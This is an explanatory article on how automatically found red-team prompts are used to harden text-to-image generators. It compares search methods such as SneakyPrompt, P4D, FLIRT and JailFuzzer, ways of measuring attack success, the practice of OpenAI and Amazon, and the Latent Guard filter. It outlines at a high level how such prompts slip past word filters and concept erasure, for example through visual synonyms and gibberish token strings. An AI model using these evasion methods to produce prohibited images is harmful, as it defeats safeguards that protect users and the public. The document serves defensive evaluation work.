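# Using automatically discovered prompts to harden text-to-image systems

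## How unsafe prompts are found and where they can be fed back

Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers train these systems on enormous collections of images, mostly from the web. The collections include pornography and gore, so the systems can produce both. To prevent this, developers add filters and retrain the models to avoid prohibited subjects. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to learn where these defences fail. A red-team prompt is one that makes the system produce a prohibited image in testing. People once wrote these prompts by hand, but software can now find thousands of them.

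A developer who has a few thousand red-team prompts will naturally want to train on them. Hardening means changing a filter, a model or an added module so that red-team prompts no longer succeed. It will very likely work on the prompts used in training, but it is harder to predict how well it will protect against unsafe prompts found by a search method that wasn't represented in the training data.

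### From prompt to picture

In a deployed system, a request first goes through the prompt filter, a classifier that accepts or rejects a prompt before any image is generated. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) describes filters that match words against a list. Other filters compute an embedding, a vector that represents a word, prompt or image inside a model, and reject prompts whose embeddings are too close to that of a forbidden phrase. *DREAM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a newer search method, notes that some commercial services also use a language model to interpret and rewrite the request.

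The next stage is the text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into the vectors that steer image generation. Later stages work only with vectors. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that gives matching texts and pictures similar vectors.

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out the remaining steps for Stable Diffusion. A denoising network starts from random noise in a compressed image space. At each step it predicts which part of the current state is noise, and the system removes some of it. The text vectors enter at every step through the network's cross-attention layers. In training, the network Φ learns to minimise the average of

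‖n − Φ(z_t, c)‖²

where n is the noise that the trainers added, z_t is the noisy image at step t and c stands for the text vectors. At generation time the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the system exaggerates the difference between them, which ties the picture more tightly to the words. A decoder then expands the result into pixels.

In the last check, Stable Diffusion's built-in classifier compares the generated image's embedding with stored text embeddings of 17 unsafe concepts, according to Yang and colleagues. If the match is too close, the user gets a black image, but the picture of the fishing boat passes.

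Red-team prompts can serve as training data at each of these places:

- **Prompt filter.** The prompts become labelled examples of text to reject.
- **Text encoder.** Fine-tuning moves an unsafe prompt's vectors to where a safe prompt's vectors would lie.
- **Denoising network.** Fine-tuning or direct editing changes what the network draws when those vectors arrive.
- **Image classifier.** The pictures that the prompts yield become labelled examples of images to block.
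- **Added module.** The developer leaves the original weights alone and trains a small extra component on the prompts.

Work on the encoder or the denoising network usually goes by the name of concept erasure: fine-tuning or editing a generator so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept, such as nudity. Kim and Qi give a general form for the denoising network. The trainer minimises

‖Φ_new(z_t, c_erase) − Φ_old(z_t, c_target)‖²

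so that the new network treats the unwanted concept as the old network treated a harmless substitute. In the simplest case c_erase comes from the plain name of the concept. Hardening with red-team prompts widens the set of vectors that count as the concept.

Where the prompts are fed back matters because each defence works on different information. A word list checks spelling, the denoising network processes vectors, and the image classifier checks only the finished image. A nonsense string can get past a word list and still produce vectors much like those of a forbidden phrase, so a defence that works on vectors is more likely to stop it. Kim and Qi point out that a developer can move a repaired CLIP encoder into any other generator that relies on CLIP, whereas repairs to a denoising network apply only to that network. But repairing the encoder requires a large and carefully built training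 set.

### The search methods

Nine search methods for finding red-team prompts recur in the experiments on hardening. They differ mainly in the material they search.

Several methods find unsafe prompts by changing tokens, the words and word fragments that a text encoder reads. SneakyPrompt replaces the tokens that trigger a filter. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presents UnlearnDiffAtk, which adds three to five tokens to the front of an existing prompt. MMA-Diffusion optimises a whole string of tokens.

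Other methods search over embeddings, which vary continuously and so offer a much larger space. P4D, introduced in *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), adjusts embeddings and maps them back to the nearest real tokens. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) also produces text. CCE, the method in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), outputs an embedding instead, so a word-based filter has no text to check.

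The remaining three use language models to write whole sentences. *FLIRT* (2023) feeds a safety classifier's result for each image back to the language model. *ART* (2024) pairs a language model with a vision-language model that suggests changes to the prompt based on the image. JailFuzzer, from *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024), uses language-model agents to mutate prompts while keeping them natural.

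| Method | What it searches | Access it needs | Readable prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | Continuous embeddings, mapped to existing tokens | Inside of the target model, plus an unprotected generator | Mostly not; one variant keeps the original prompt and reads better |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | A few existing tokens before a prompt | Parameters of the target model | Partly: odd tokens, then the original text |
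| MMA-Diffusion | Existing tokens | A text encoder, the target's own or a stand-in | No |
| SneakyPrompt | Replacement tokens | Queries to the target, plus a local text encoder | Partly: ordinary sentences with invented words |
| Ring-A-Bell | Text-embedding space, converted to tokens | A text encoder, but no access to the denoising network | No |
| CCE | Continuous word embeddings | Components of the erased model | No text at all |
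| FLIRT | Whole sentences | Queries, plus an image safety classifier | Yes |
| ART | Whole sentences | Queries | Yes, and harmless in appearance |
| JailFuzzer | Whole sentences | Queries, with language-model agents run separately | Yes |

*ART* lists FLIRT among the methods that need gradients from the generator, directly or indirectly. The table instead follows the description in *FLIRT*, which mentions only prompts, output images and a classifier's results.

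Readability can determine whether an attack succeeds. Li and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. MMA-Diffusion's unreadable prompts had a success rate of 0.0 percent against the filter, while FLIRT's readable prompts had a success rate of 91.9 percent. A defence that performs well against unreadable prompts may therefore be detecting only that they are unreadable.

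Searches with more access are not reliably more successful, either. The same researchers ran P4D and FLIRT against CA, a version of Stable Diffusion with concept erasure. P4D reached 52.0 percent on sexual content and FLIRT 26.0 percent, but on violence P4D reached 26.0 percent and FLIRT 64.4 percent. Since the ranking flipped within a single model, it makes little sense to pick one search as the strongest and test against it alone.

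The original experiments are now dated, since they ran mostly on early Stable Diffusion versions and, in SneakyPrompt's case, on DALL·E 2. In 2025, Li and colleagues transferred prompts from the newer DREAM and two older searches, MMA-Diffusion and FLIRT, to commercial services. All three methods succeeded far less often than they had on Stable Diffusion 1.5, though DREAM held up best. Human raters counted 32.3 percent of DREAM's prompts as successful on DALL·E 3, compared with 7.3 percent of MMA-Diffusion's and 2.8 percent of FLIRT's. On Midjourney, the figures were 35.7, 18.2 and 10.0 percent, respectively.

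### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of test prompts that yield a prohibited image. Li and colleagues call it prompt success rate. They generate three images per prompt from different random noise and count the prompt as a success if at least one is unsafe. Some names are misleading. The "erasure success rate" in Kim and Qi is the share of images that still show the erased concept, so lower is better.

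The measured success rate depends considerably on the number of images generated per prompt. If each image independently has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, the success rate for N images, meaning the chance that at least one is unsafe, is 1 − 0.8^N. That is 20 percent for one image, 49 percent for three and 74 percent for six. The number of images also affects how much a defence appears to help. Cutting the chance per image from 50 to 20 percent reduces the success rate by 60 percent if testers generate one image per prompt, but by 44 percent, from 87.5 to 48.8 percent, if they generate three.

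In the tests by Li and colleagues, every method's success rate rose with N, the number of images generated per prompt, and nearly levelled off after six. If each image had an independent 20 percent chance of success, the rate would have kept rising well past six images, which suggests that some prompts work almost every time and others almost never. The ranking of the methods stayed the same as N grew, so comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between papers that used different values of N.

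Li and colleagues mostly used the Multi-headed Safety Classifier (MHSC), which scores different kinds of unsafe content separately, to decide which images were unsafe. They checked it on 256 images from their own prompts, half of them safe. It missed 7.0 percent of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of the safe ones. Errors of that size matter much more when the success rate is 5 percent than when it is 80 percent. If a hardened model produced only safe images and the false alarms were independent, drawing three images per prompt would still give a measured success rate of about 19 percent. The real floor is probably lower because images from one prompt resemble each other, and the 6.7 percent is based on only about 128 images. Even so, small differences between success rates near zero may reflect classifier errors.

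If the same classifier both scores the images and blocks them, measured success falls to zero, because every image it would count as unsafe has already been blocked. Li and colleagues had this problem when they used MHSC as the system's filter, so they turned to human ratings. With the filter set to wrongly block 1 percent of harmless images, people judged 43.3 percent of DREAM's prompts successful. With it set to wrongly block 5 percent, they judged 16.7 percent successful.

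Papers also define success differently. *ART* counts a success only when its detectors classify the prompt as safe and the image as unsafe. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires the unsafe image to resemble the one the original prompt described, on the assumption that people who misuse a model want particular content. In its own tests, ART had success rates of 56 to 63 percent on three open models. In tests by Li and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scored 14.9 percent on sexual content and 29.2 percent on violence. The models, categories and judges all differed, so neither result refutes the other.

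Even the search settings affect an attack's success rate. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* reports 14.74 percent success against ESD, an early concept-erasure method, with one parameter set to 8, and 35.79 percent with it set to 16. An attack success rate therefore depends on the search, the budget and the judge as well as the system.

### What hardening costs

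The second measurement is utility, or how well the system still serves harmless prompts. It is needed because a generator that returned a grey square for every request would have an attack success rate of zero.

Researchers usually measure image quality with FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of a reference batch, as an image-recognition network represents them. Lower is better. They usually measure the match to the prompt with CLIP score, the similarity between the prompt's embedding and the image's, where higher is better. Kim and Qi report that researchers commonly compute both on COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs. They also warn that broad averages can miss local damage. For instance, erasing Van Gogh's style may alter how the model reproduces the styles of other artists of the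 period.

Filters need a third measure, the share of harmless requests that they wrongly block, because FID and CLIP score don't account for pictures the user never received. Wrongful blocking also adds up when a developer stacks defences. Three filters that each independently block 5 percent of harmless requests together block 14.3 percent. The total can never exceed the sum of the individual rates, so Li and colleagues overstate the growth when they call it exponential. Red-team searches can also help find wrongly blocked requests. Amazon adapted FLIRT for its own models and, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), used it to look for false refusals as well as prohibited output.

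### Three tests that sound alike

Suppose a developer hardens a system with prompts from search method A and reports that attacks have become much rarer. The evidence could come from any of three tests. The first uses new prompts from A that the training did not include. The second, a stored-prompt test, replays a fixed set of prompts collected earlier with another method, B, against the hardened system. The third, a fresh-search test, runs B again with the hardened system as its target.

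The following numbers are invented. The relative reduction is the drop in attack success rate divided by the rate before hardening.

| Test (invented example) | Before hardening | After hardening | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from A | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| Stored prompts from B | 60% | 40% | 33% |
| Fresh search by B | 80% | 70% | 12.5% |

The 94 percent result means that the defence learned something general about A's prompts, since it had not seen these ones before. It may have learned their underlying meaning or a quirk of A's style. B's stored prompts help to tell which, because they lack A's quirks, and about a third of the benefit carries over to them. But nobody adapted those prompts to the new defence, whereas a fresh search with B does adapt and finds the weaknesses that remain. Someone who uses method B against the hardened system today will succeed with 70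 percent of B's prompts.

The three reductions average about 46 percent, which doesn't match any real situation. Readers who see only the 94 percent figure may assume that B fell from 80 to about 5. If only one figure could go on the cover, the remaining 70 percent would mislead least, though that depends on which B the developer picked.

Experiments show the same kind of gap. Chin and colleagues took prompts that existing safety mechanisms for Stable Diffusion had handled correctly, so replaying them would have scored the models as safe. When P4D started its search from these prompts, it turned about half of them into successful ones. Those models are old, but in 2025 Li and colleagues reported a similar result for a filter that combines a keyword list with a gibberish detector. On sexual content, MMA-Diffusion's fixed prompts scored 0.0 percent, while FLIRT and JailFuzzer, which searched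 against that system, scored 44.6 and 59.1 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that fixed prompt sets can create a false sense of safety. That conclusion is sound, but this comparison does not isolate the cause. P4D also searches against each target and scored 0.0 percent, presumably because the filter rejects even well-adapted gibberish, so part of the gap comes from how readable the prompts are.

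Stored prompts remain popular because reusing them takes little compute. Li and colleagues estimate that P4D needs about 30 minutes on an A100 graphics processor to find one prompt. Finding a thousand new prompts would take about 500 hours, and the search would have to be repeated for every new version of the defence.

Yang and colleagues distinguish prompts used once from prompts saved for reuse, and note that saved prompts may work less often because the generator starts from new random noise. Some stored prompts would therefore fail even if the developer had changed nothing. The baseline for a stored-prompt test has to come from replaying the same prompts on the unhardened system, as the 60 percent in the invented example does. Using the success rate from the original search would attribute failures due to chance to the defence.

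A fresh search can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Chin and colleagues found that, with some safety mechanisms, P4D's search went better when the mechanism was switched off, and the prompts it found still worked once the mechanism was back on. A low score in a fresh-search test may therefore mean that the weakness is gone, or only that that search can no longer find it.

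## What companies do with red-team prompts

A company that sells an image generator can use a red-team prompt in three ways. It can train on the prompt or on similar examples. It can keep the prompt as a regression test, replaying it after each change to the system to check that the old failure hasn't returned. And if the prompt produces a picture that is clearly harmful but breaks no existing rule, the company can change its policy. A regression test doesn't protect anyone by itself, and because it only replays stored prompts, it can't reveal the weaknesses that a fresh search would find.

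OpenAI and Amazon both document regression tests. Amazon also says, in a single sentence, that red-team findings shape its training data, while OpenAI does not say whether its own findings do.

### DALL·E 3

Although OpenAI has since released several newer image models, its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) is still worth studying because it reports a safety classifier's scores at each stage of its improvement, and almost none of that improvement appeared on the red-team test set.

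Outside testers found that early versions were vulnerable to "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like a prohibited subject. A prompt filter is unlikely to catch them, because nothing in the text is objectionable. OpenAI concluded that it needed several layers of defence. One of them was a new classifier that checks every finished image for "racy" content, the company's term for nudity and sexual material.

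The classifier consists of CLIP's image encoder, which OpenAI left unchanged, and a small added network that outputs a safety score. The hard part was labeling the training images. OpenAI first ran a text classifier over users' prompts and gave each image the label of its prompt, but some labels were wrong because an unsafe-looking prompt can still yield a safe image. The company then corrected them with Microsoft's image-moderation service, after checking 1,024 images by hand to choose a threshold. To help the classifier catch images in which only a small area is offensive, OpenAI pasted racy pictures over a fifth of the area of harmless ones. It also made a second batch with harmless pictures pasted in, so that the classifier couldn't rely on spotting the pasting.

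The scores below are AUC values, which give the percent chance that the classifier rates a random racy image as riskier than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 50. Each row adds one step to the row above.

| Version of the classifier | Red-team set | Early-user set |
|---|---|---|
| Labels taken mostly from prompts | 98.4 | 63.7 |
| Better training settings | 99.3 | 73.9 |
| Corrected labels | 99.1 | 81.1 |
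| More corrected data | 98.8 | 82.6 |
| Pasted images | 98.8 | 85.1 |

On images from early users, the version in the second row scored 73.9, and the remaining steps added another 11 points. The red-team column alone would have given OpenAI no reason to continue past that version, because the first version already did so well on the red-team set that there was almost no room for later progress to appear. Once a system handles nearly all of any regression set, the set can still reveal a decline but little further improvement.

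The work also reduced the share of harmless images that the classifier wrongly flagged, from 22.3 to 10.4 percent on another of OpenAI's test sets. On the early-user set, the share of racy images that it caught rose from 73.5 to 93.9 percent. The last part of that gain came from checking three crops of each image instead of one.

OpenAI doesn't mention red-team prompts as a source of training images. It does say that it used some failures from early users, such as nudity in medical scenes, to improve the system, but it doesn't explain how.

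OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 with 500 prompts, written by GPT-4, that asked for pictures of public figures. With the early version, 2.5 percent of the resulting images showed a public figure, and with the launch version none did. OpenAI had added refusals, a longer blocklist, automatic rewriting of prompts and an output classifier between the two versions, so we can't tell from these figures which changes caused the drop. The company also reran 500 prompts from early users that had seemed likely to produce public figures. About 0.7 percent still did, and the system refused 62.8 percent. These prompts were less explicit than GPT-4's, so some of the refused requests may have been legitimate, but OpenAI reports no rate of wrongful refusals.

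*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI turned testers' prompts into a regression test. The red team had found gaps in the defences against misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI took prompts from selected areas as seeds, and GPT-4 wrote many more like them. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model in front of DALL·E 3 either refused each request or rewrote it sufficiently. The test is easy to repeat, but it covers only text, so a visual synonym could in principle pass and still produce a prohibited picture.

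In the same white paper, Ahmad and colleagues explain that after a red-team campaign, staff sort the findings by whether an existing policy covers them. If no policy covers a finding, staff have to decide whether to write a new one or change what they want the model to do.

### GPT-4o image generation

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with image generation built into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three layers of defence. The chat model can refuse to start generating an image. Classifiers can block the prompt or an uploaded picture. After generation, other classifiers can block the result, as can a "safety-focused reasoning monitor", a model trained to reason about OpenAI's content rules.

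Outside testers, some from the data company Scale AI, attacked the system by hand and were free to develop their own ways around its safeguards. OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test and reran its defences on them. It also used software to write thousands of conversations from the text of its policies, and assembled a third set to reflect real use. For each set, it measured how often the system produced prohibited output and how often the system refused a permitted request. The table converts OpenAI's scores into failure rates.

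| Source of prompts | Unsafe output, without → with chat refusals | Wrongful refusals, without → with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Human red team | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Machine-written | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

The two figures in each cell compare the system with and without the chat model's refusals, so they don't measure the effect of training on the prompts. OpenAI reports no such training.

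What they do show is the price of a layer. On the human red team's prompts, chat refusals cut unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points and raised wrongful refusals by 8.5. Both changes were largest for violent, abusive and hateful images. There, unsafe output on 1,266 human-written examples fell from 8.6 to 4.8 percent while wrongful refusals rose from 8.3 to 20.5 percent. Anyone who saw only the safety column would count the extra layer as a clear gain. (Very small categories deserve caution. For instructions for illicit activities, OpenAI reports a safety score of 99.9 percent on 25 human-written examples, which can't come from a single pass-or-fail verdict on each.)

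OpenAI takes the similar results on human-written and machine-written prompts as a sign that its policies work consistently. This is partly justified, since two quite different sources of prompts gave unsafe rates within about a percentage point of each other. But OpenAI describes no step in which the prompt-writing software learned from the system's responses and tried again. Both sets are therefore closer to stored prompts than to a search, and we can infer little from their similar results about what FLIRT or JailFuzzer would find.

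Surprisingly, the real-world prompts produced more unsafe output than either adversarial set, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The wrongful refusal rate was under 1 percent, which suggests that the filters seldom react to everyday wording, harmful or not. A good score on red-team prompts therefore didn't set an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

### ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5

In April 2026, OpenAI published its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, which 2026 papers call GPT-image-2. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce prohibited images and tested the generator, the check on prompts and the check on images separately. A grading model judged every image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. In standard mode, the generator made a prohibited image for 685 prompts, or 22.0 percent. The image check caught 598 of these. The prompt check would have caught 529, including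 60 of the 87 that the image check missed. Together, the two checks missed 27 prohibited images, or 0.87 percent of all attempts.

The low figure of 60 matters to anyone planning to harden a prompt filter. In a system with a good image check, most of what the filter stops would never have reached the user. The filter still saves computing time and covers some of the image check's blind spots, but measuring the filter alone will overstate the improvement in the whole system.

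OpenAI had trained the model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones in "thinking" mode, where it reasons and uses tools before it draws. The generator then produced prohibited images in only 6.7 percent of attempts. The two checks caught 87.5 percent of those, compared with 96.1 percent in standard mode, perhaps because the training had already removed the obvious cases. The final unsafe rate was 0.84 percent, almost the same as in standard mode.

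These rates are for single images. A user who tried each prompt three times in standard mode could succeed with up to 2.6 percent of the prompts.

OpenAI's later, undated *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers two successor models, Sunburst and Flare. It compares them with Images 2.0 on what OpenAI calls a "fixed adversarial test set". This is a regression test, in which the same prompts are run on the old system and the new ones. The table gives the share of prompts for which an unsafe image would have reached the user.

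| Category | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |

OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant, including the drop from 2.07 to 0.52 percent on sexual content. This is probably because the counts are so small. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with four, one and two unsafe images from a set of 193 prompts, and those for extremism with a single image out of 39. At rates this low, a regression test would need many thousands of prompts to detect an improvement, though a smaller one would still catch a serious relapse.

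Sunburst also relied far more on blocking for sexual prompts than for the rest. It answered 77.0 percent of all the adversarial prompts with a safe image, but only 10.4 percent of the sexual ones. For 89.1 percent of the sexual prompts, it showed no image.

Rates in the two cards aren't comparable. For Images 2.0, 0.87 percent of attempts remained unsafe in standard mode in April, but 1.64 percent did when the model served as the baseline for its successors. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The prompts, the grading, or the configuration of the safeguards may have changed, but outside readers can't tell which.

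OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained on any of these prompts. In both cards, it says it improved its safety classifier with new training to address "the feedback we've collected", which might include red-team prompts, user reports or the mistakes of its own monitors. It also doesn't report testing the finished system with a search method that adapts to it. Neither card includes a rate of wrongful refusals, which OpenAI had published in 2025. This omission matters because the 2025 figures showed how much an extra layer can raise that rate, and nobody outside the company can now check whether a drop in unsafe images came with more blocking of harmless ones.

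The clearest policy change followed OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 with prompts for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert found a few of the results accurate enough to be potentially useful. In response, OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy specifically for images, and its reasoning monitor now applies that policy to every input and output. OpenAI kept the policy for Images 2.5, even though its tests put neither new model over its threshold for high biological capability. Because the monitor applies written rules, OpenAI could act on the finding without collecting thousands of similar prompts.

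### Amazon's Nova models

Amazon launched its image generator, Nova Canvas, in December 2024 and sold it through its cloud service Bedrock. AWS's *Nova Canvas* lists the model's end of life as 30 September 2026. A newer model, Nova 2 Omni, produces both text and images.

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* is more explicit about training than any of OpenAI's cards. When red teaming or other tests reveal a risk, Amazon's staff collect "semantically similar examples" and include them in later rounds of fine-tuning, both on worked demonstrations and on human preferences. Two other Amazon disclosures are broadly consistent with this. In a transparency report hosted by Stanford, Amazon lists red teaming among three feedback methods it uses to improve its models. In a statement on an OECD site, it describes improving the model, the test sets or both after each round of testing.

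It is less certain how far this applies to images, because the Nova report covers a family of models, three of which produce only text. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning and safety-filter tuning among the ways to control the image generator, but doesn't link either to red-team prompts. It is reasonable to suppose that some red-team findings reached Canvas by one of these routes, though Amazon doesn't explicitly say so.

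Training on similar examples instead of the original prompts also keeps the originals available for testing. This test is lenient, however, because the training data included close variants of the prompts. Good results are weak evidence that the system can handle prompts found by a different search method.

Amazon also uses red-team findings as regression tests. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* describes internal benchmarks that staff kept updating with red-team results, partly to avoid overfitting and partly to keep models from regressing on known risks. Regular updates are a sensible way to avoid the problem with DALL·E 3's red-team set, which was too easy to show progress. Amazon started testing earlier with Nova 2. *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, describes how Amazon and the testing firm Chatterbox Labs ran frequent safety evaluations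 throughout development, including on early versions of the models. Testers usually see only the final or nearly final version.

The prompts came from several independent sources. Amazon's own red team developed over 300 attack techniques and tried them individually and chained together. The outside firm ActiveFence supplied more than 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories, and Amazon's adapted version of FLIRT generated more from seeds that human evaluators had picked. Amazon can run FLIRT again on each new version of the model, which would properly test it against newly discovered prompts.

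Amazon could train on prompts from one of these sources and measure how much protection carries over to the others. The Nova report's section on responsible AI doesn't include such a result. It also contains no rates of unsafe images for Canvas, before or after any change, and no rates of wrongful refusals, although Amazon states that it used FLIRT to look for such refusals.

Amazon's comparison of image quality for Nova 2 Omni also leaves out wrongful refusals. Human raters compared the model's pictures with those of competitors on 1,000 prompts about matters such as typography, physics and spatial relations. Amazon dropped any prompt that either system's content filter blocked. Since the prompts were meant to test image quality, most of these blocks were presumably mistakes, and counting them would have roughly measured how often each system refuses harmless requests.

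Amazon has less access to its customers' prompts than OpenAI had during DALL·E 3's trial, when OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests. AWS states that Bedrock neither stores nor reviews customer prompts, so an attack that a customer discovers won't enter Amazon's training data or regression tests unless somebody reports it or a red team also finds it. Varied red-team sources are therefore more important for Amazon, because the DALL·E 3 scores showed how much red-team images can differ from users' images.

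### Google and Adversarial Nibbler

Google took part in an effort to make red-team prompts a public resource. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Parrish, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) proposed an open competition to find prompts that look harmless but produce unsafe images. The lead author worked at Google, and others worked at Cohere and several universities. The platform Kaggle and the industry consortium MLCommons supported the competition. One stated aim was to help developers make future models safer, which could include training as well as testing, but this is not evidence that Google trained any of its own image models on the results.

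The competition produced a benchmark. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) presents the prompts with annotations and a tool for exploring them. People wrote the prompts in ordinary language, so they usefully complement the mostly unreadable output of P4D and MMA-Diffusion.

Replaying the raw collection, however, would give a skewed score. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) reports that the four rounds yielded 6,105 prompts, of which only 3,748 were unique, and that sexual content outnumbered hate by eight to one. A defence that did well on sexual content and badly on hate could still get a good average. To correct for this, the paper draws 250 prompts from each of four categories (bias, hate, sexual and violent content), taken from as many participants as possible, and uses the resulting 1,000 as seeds for machine-written prompts.

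Publishing such a set also limits how long it stays useful as a test. Any developer can download the prompts and train on them, after which a low attack success rate on Nibbler may only reflect that training. The annotations stay useful longer because participants recorded the strategies behind their prompts, and testers can use those strategies to write new prompts.

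## Latent Guard and GuardT2I: training a prompt filter

A prompt filter is the easiest part of an image system to retrain, because the developer can do it without changing the generator. Companies publish little about how they train their filters, but in 2024 researchers described two in detail, Latent Guard and GuardT2I. Neither was trained on red-team prompts, but both detect many of them. Anyone who trains a filter on red-team prompts should therefore show that it outperforms these two.

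Both filters work with the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so their scores apply to an older generation of systems. Other researchers later tested both on the same prompts and got weaker results than the original papers reported.

### How Latent Guard works

Word lists miss rephrased requests. An ordinary classifier handles rephrasing better, but its developer has to label many examples and retrain it to block anything new. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) keeps a list of forbidden concepts but checks for them in the text encoder's output, so it can recognise a concept even when the exact word is missing.

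The language model Mixtral 8x7B generated the training data. It first listed harmful concepts, such as "murder". For each concept, it wrote image captions of up to 20 words that contained the exact word. It then rewrote each caption to remove the harm, so a caption about a man's murder might become "a man gets kissed". Because both captions are about a man, the filter has to distinguish them by what happens to him.

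The resulting dataset, CoPro, contains 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. Only 65,056 of the prompts served for training: 32,528 unsafe captions about 578 of the concepts, and a safe counterpart for each. Liu and colleagues held back the other 145 concepts for validation and testing. About half of the dataset consists of variants in which a synonym or an adversarial string replaces the concept word. (AlignGuard later used a successor, CoProV2, for preference training of the generator itself.)

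The text encoder, which stays unchanged, processes the prompt and every concept on the list. For each concept, a small trained network called the mapping layer then computes one embedding for the concept and one for the prompt. It computes the prompt's embedding by cross-attention, giving more weight to the words related to that concept. For "murder", the verb "murdered" should get a high weight and "a man" a low one. The prompt therefore has a different embedding for each concept.

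Training adjusts the mapping layer with a contrastive loss, which pulls matching embeddings together and pushes the others apart. In its standard form, with one match per concept, the loss is

L = −Σ_b log [ exp(s(h_c^b, h_u^b)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(h_c^b, h_k)/τ) ]

where b counts the concepts in a training batch, h_c^b is the embedding of concept b, and h_u^b is the embedding of an unsafe caption about it. The function s measures similarity, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. The sum over k runs over the matching caption and all the other captions in the batch, safe and unsafe. In batches of 64, each concept has one caption to approach and 127 to move away from, including the safe counterpart of its own caption.

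When Liu and colleagues left the safe captions out of the loss, the AUC for synonyms of the training concepts fell from 91.4 to 60.7, not far above the 50 expected from guessing.

When a user submits a prompt, the filter measures the cosine distance between each listed concept and the prompt's embedding for that concept. It blocks the prompt if any distance is below a threshold γ. With 578 concepts, this added about one millisecond per prompt.

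### Familiar concepts, new concepts and missing ones

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on mixtures of safe and unsafe prompts, where guessing would score about 50 percent. They also tested a plain word list with the same entries.

| How the unsafe prompts express the concept | Latent Guard, 578 training concepts | Latent Guard, 145 new concepts | Word list, training concepts | Word list, new concepts |
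|---|---|---|---|---|
| The listed word | 86.8% | 86.7% | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| A synonym | 82.8% | 82.4% | 54.9% | 48.2% |
| An adversarial string | 82.9% | 81.9% | 58.7% | 49.4% |

The word list did slightly better than Latent Guard when the exact words for the new concepts appeared, and no better than guessing when they didn't. Latent Guard lost only four or five points without the exact words. Its scores on the new concepts nearly match those on the training concepts, which suggests that the mapping layer learned to match concepts to prompts in general rather than just memorising 578 topics.

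However, the "new" concepts were new only in the sense that they were absent from training. All 145 were on the filter's list during the test. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the list, accuracy on prompts with the exact words fell to 62.0 percent for the new concepts and 81.0 percent for the training concepts. The gap may simply reflect the length of the list, since a tenth leaves about 15 new concepts and 58 training concepts. Either way, Latent Guard can catch synonyms of a listed word, but it protects much less well against a harm that isn't close in meaning to anything on the list.

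The adversarial row also needs to be read with care, because its prompts were made to attack the text encoder, not Latent Guard. Liu and colleagues used a search like MMA-Diffusion's to replace the concept word with 20 tokens, chosen so that the encoder would treat the new caption like the old one. Latent Guard reads the encoder's output, so it is well placed to detect these prompts. Accuracy was similar on prompts from Ring-A-Bell (87.0 percent), SneakyPrompt (80.6) and P4D (80.1), but those searches also rely on CLIP's embeddings. All of these are stored-prompt tests. Liu and colleagues warn that people could use the published weights to craft attacks on Latent Guard itself, but they don't report a fresh-search test of this.

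Attack data entered the system only when Liu and colleagues set the threshold γ, which controls how strict the filter is. They set it on CoPro's validation sets, some of which contain adversarial strings. The mapping layer never trained on such strings.

Many of CoPro's unsafe prompts also aren't very dangerous. Only 23.2 percent of the unsafe test prompts with the exact words led Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce an image that two standard classifiers flagged. Accuracy on CoPro therefore measures how well the filter recognises topics, which isn't quite the same as how many prohibited images it prevents. On Unsafe Diffusion, a separate public collection of prompts, the filter cut the share of flagged images from 47.1 to 2.9 percent, but it classified only 79.4 percent of the prompts correctly, even with a threshold tuned on that collection. Since so few flagged images remained, many of its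 errors were probably harmless prompts that it blocked.

### Answering a failure with a new entry

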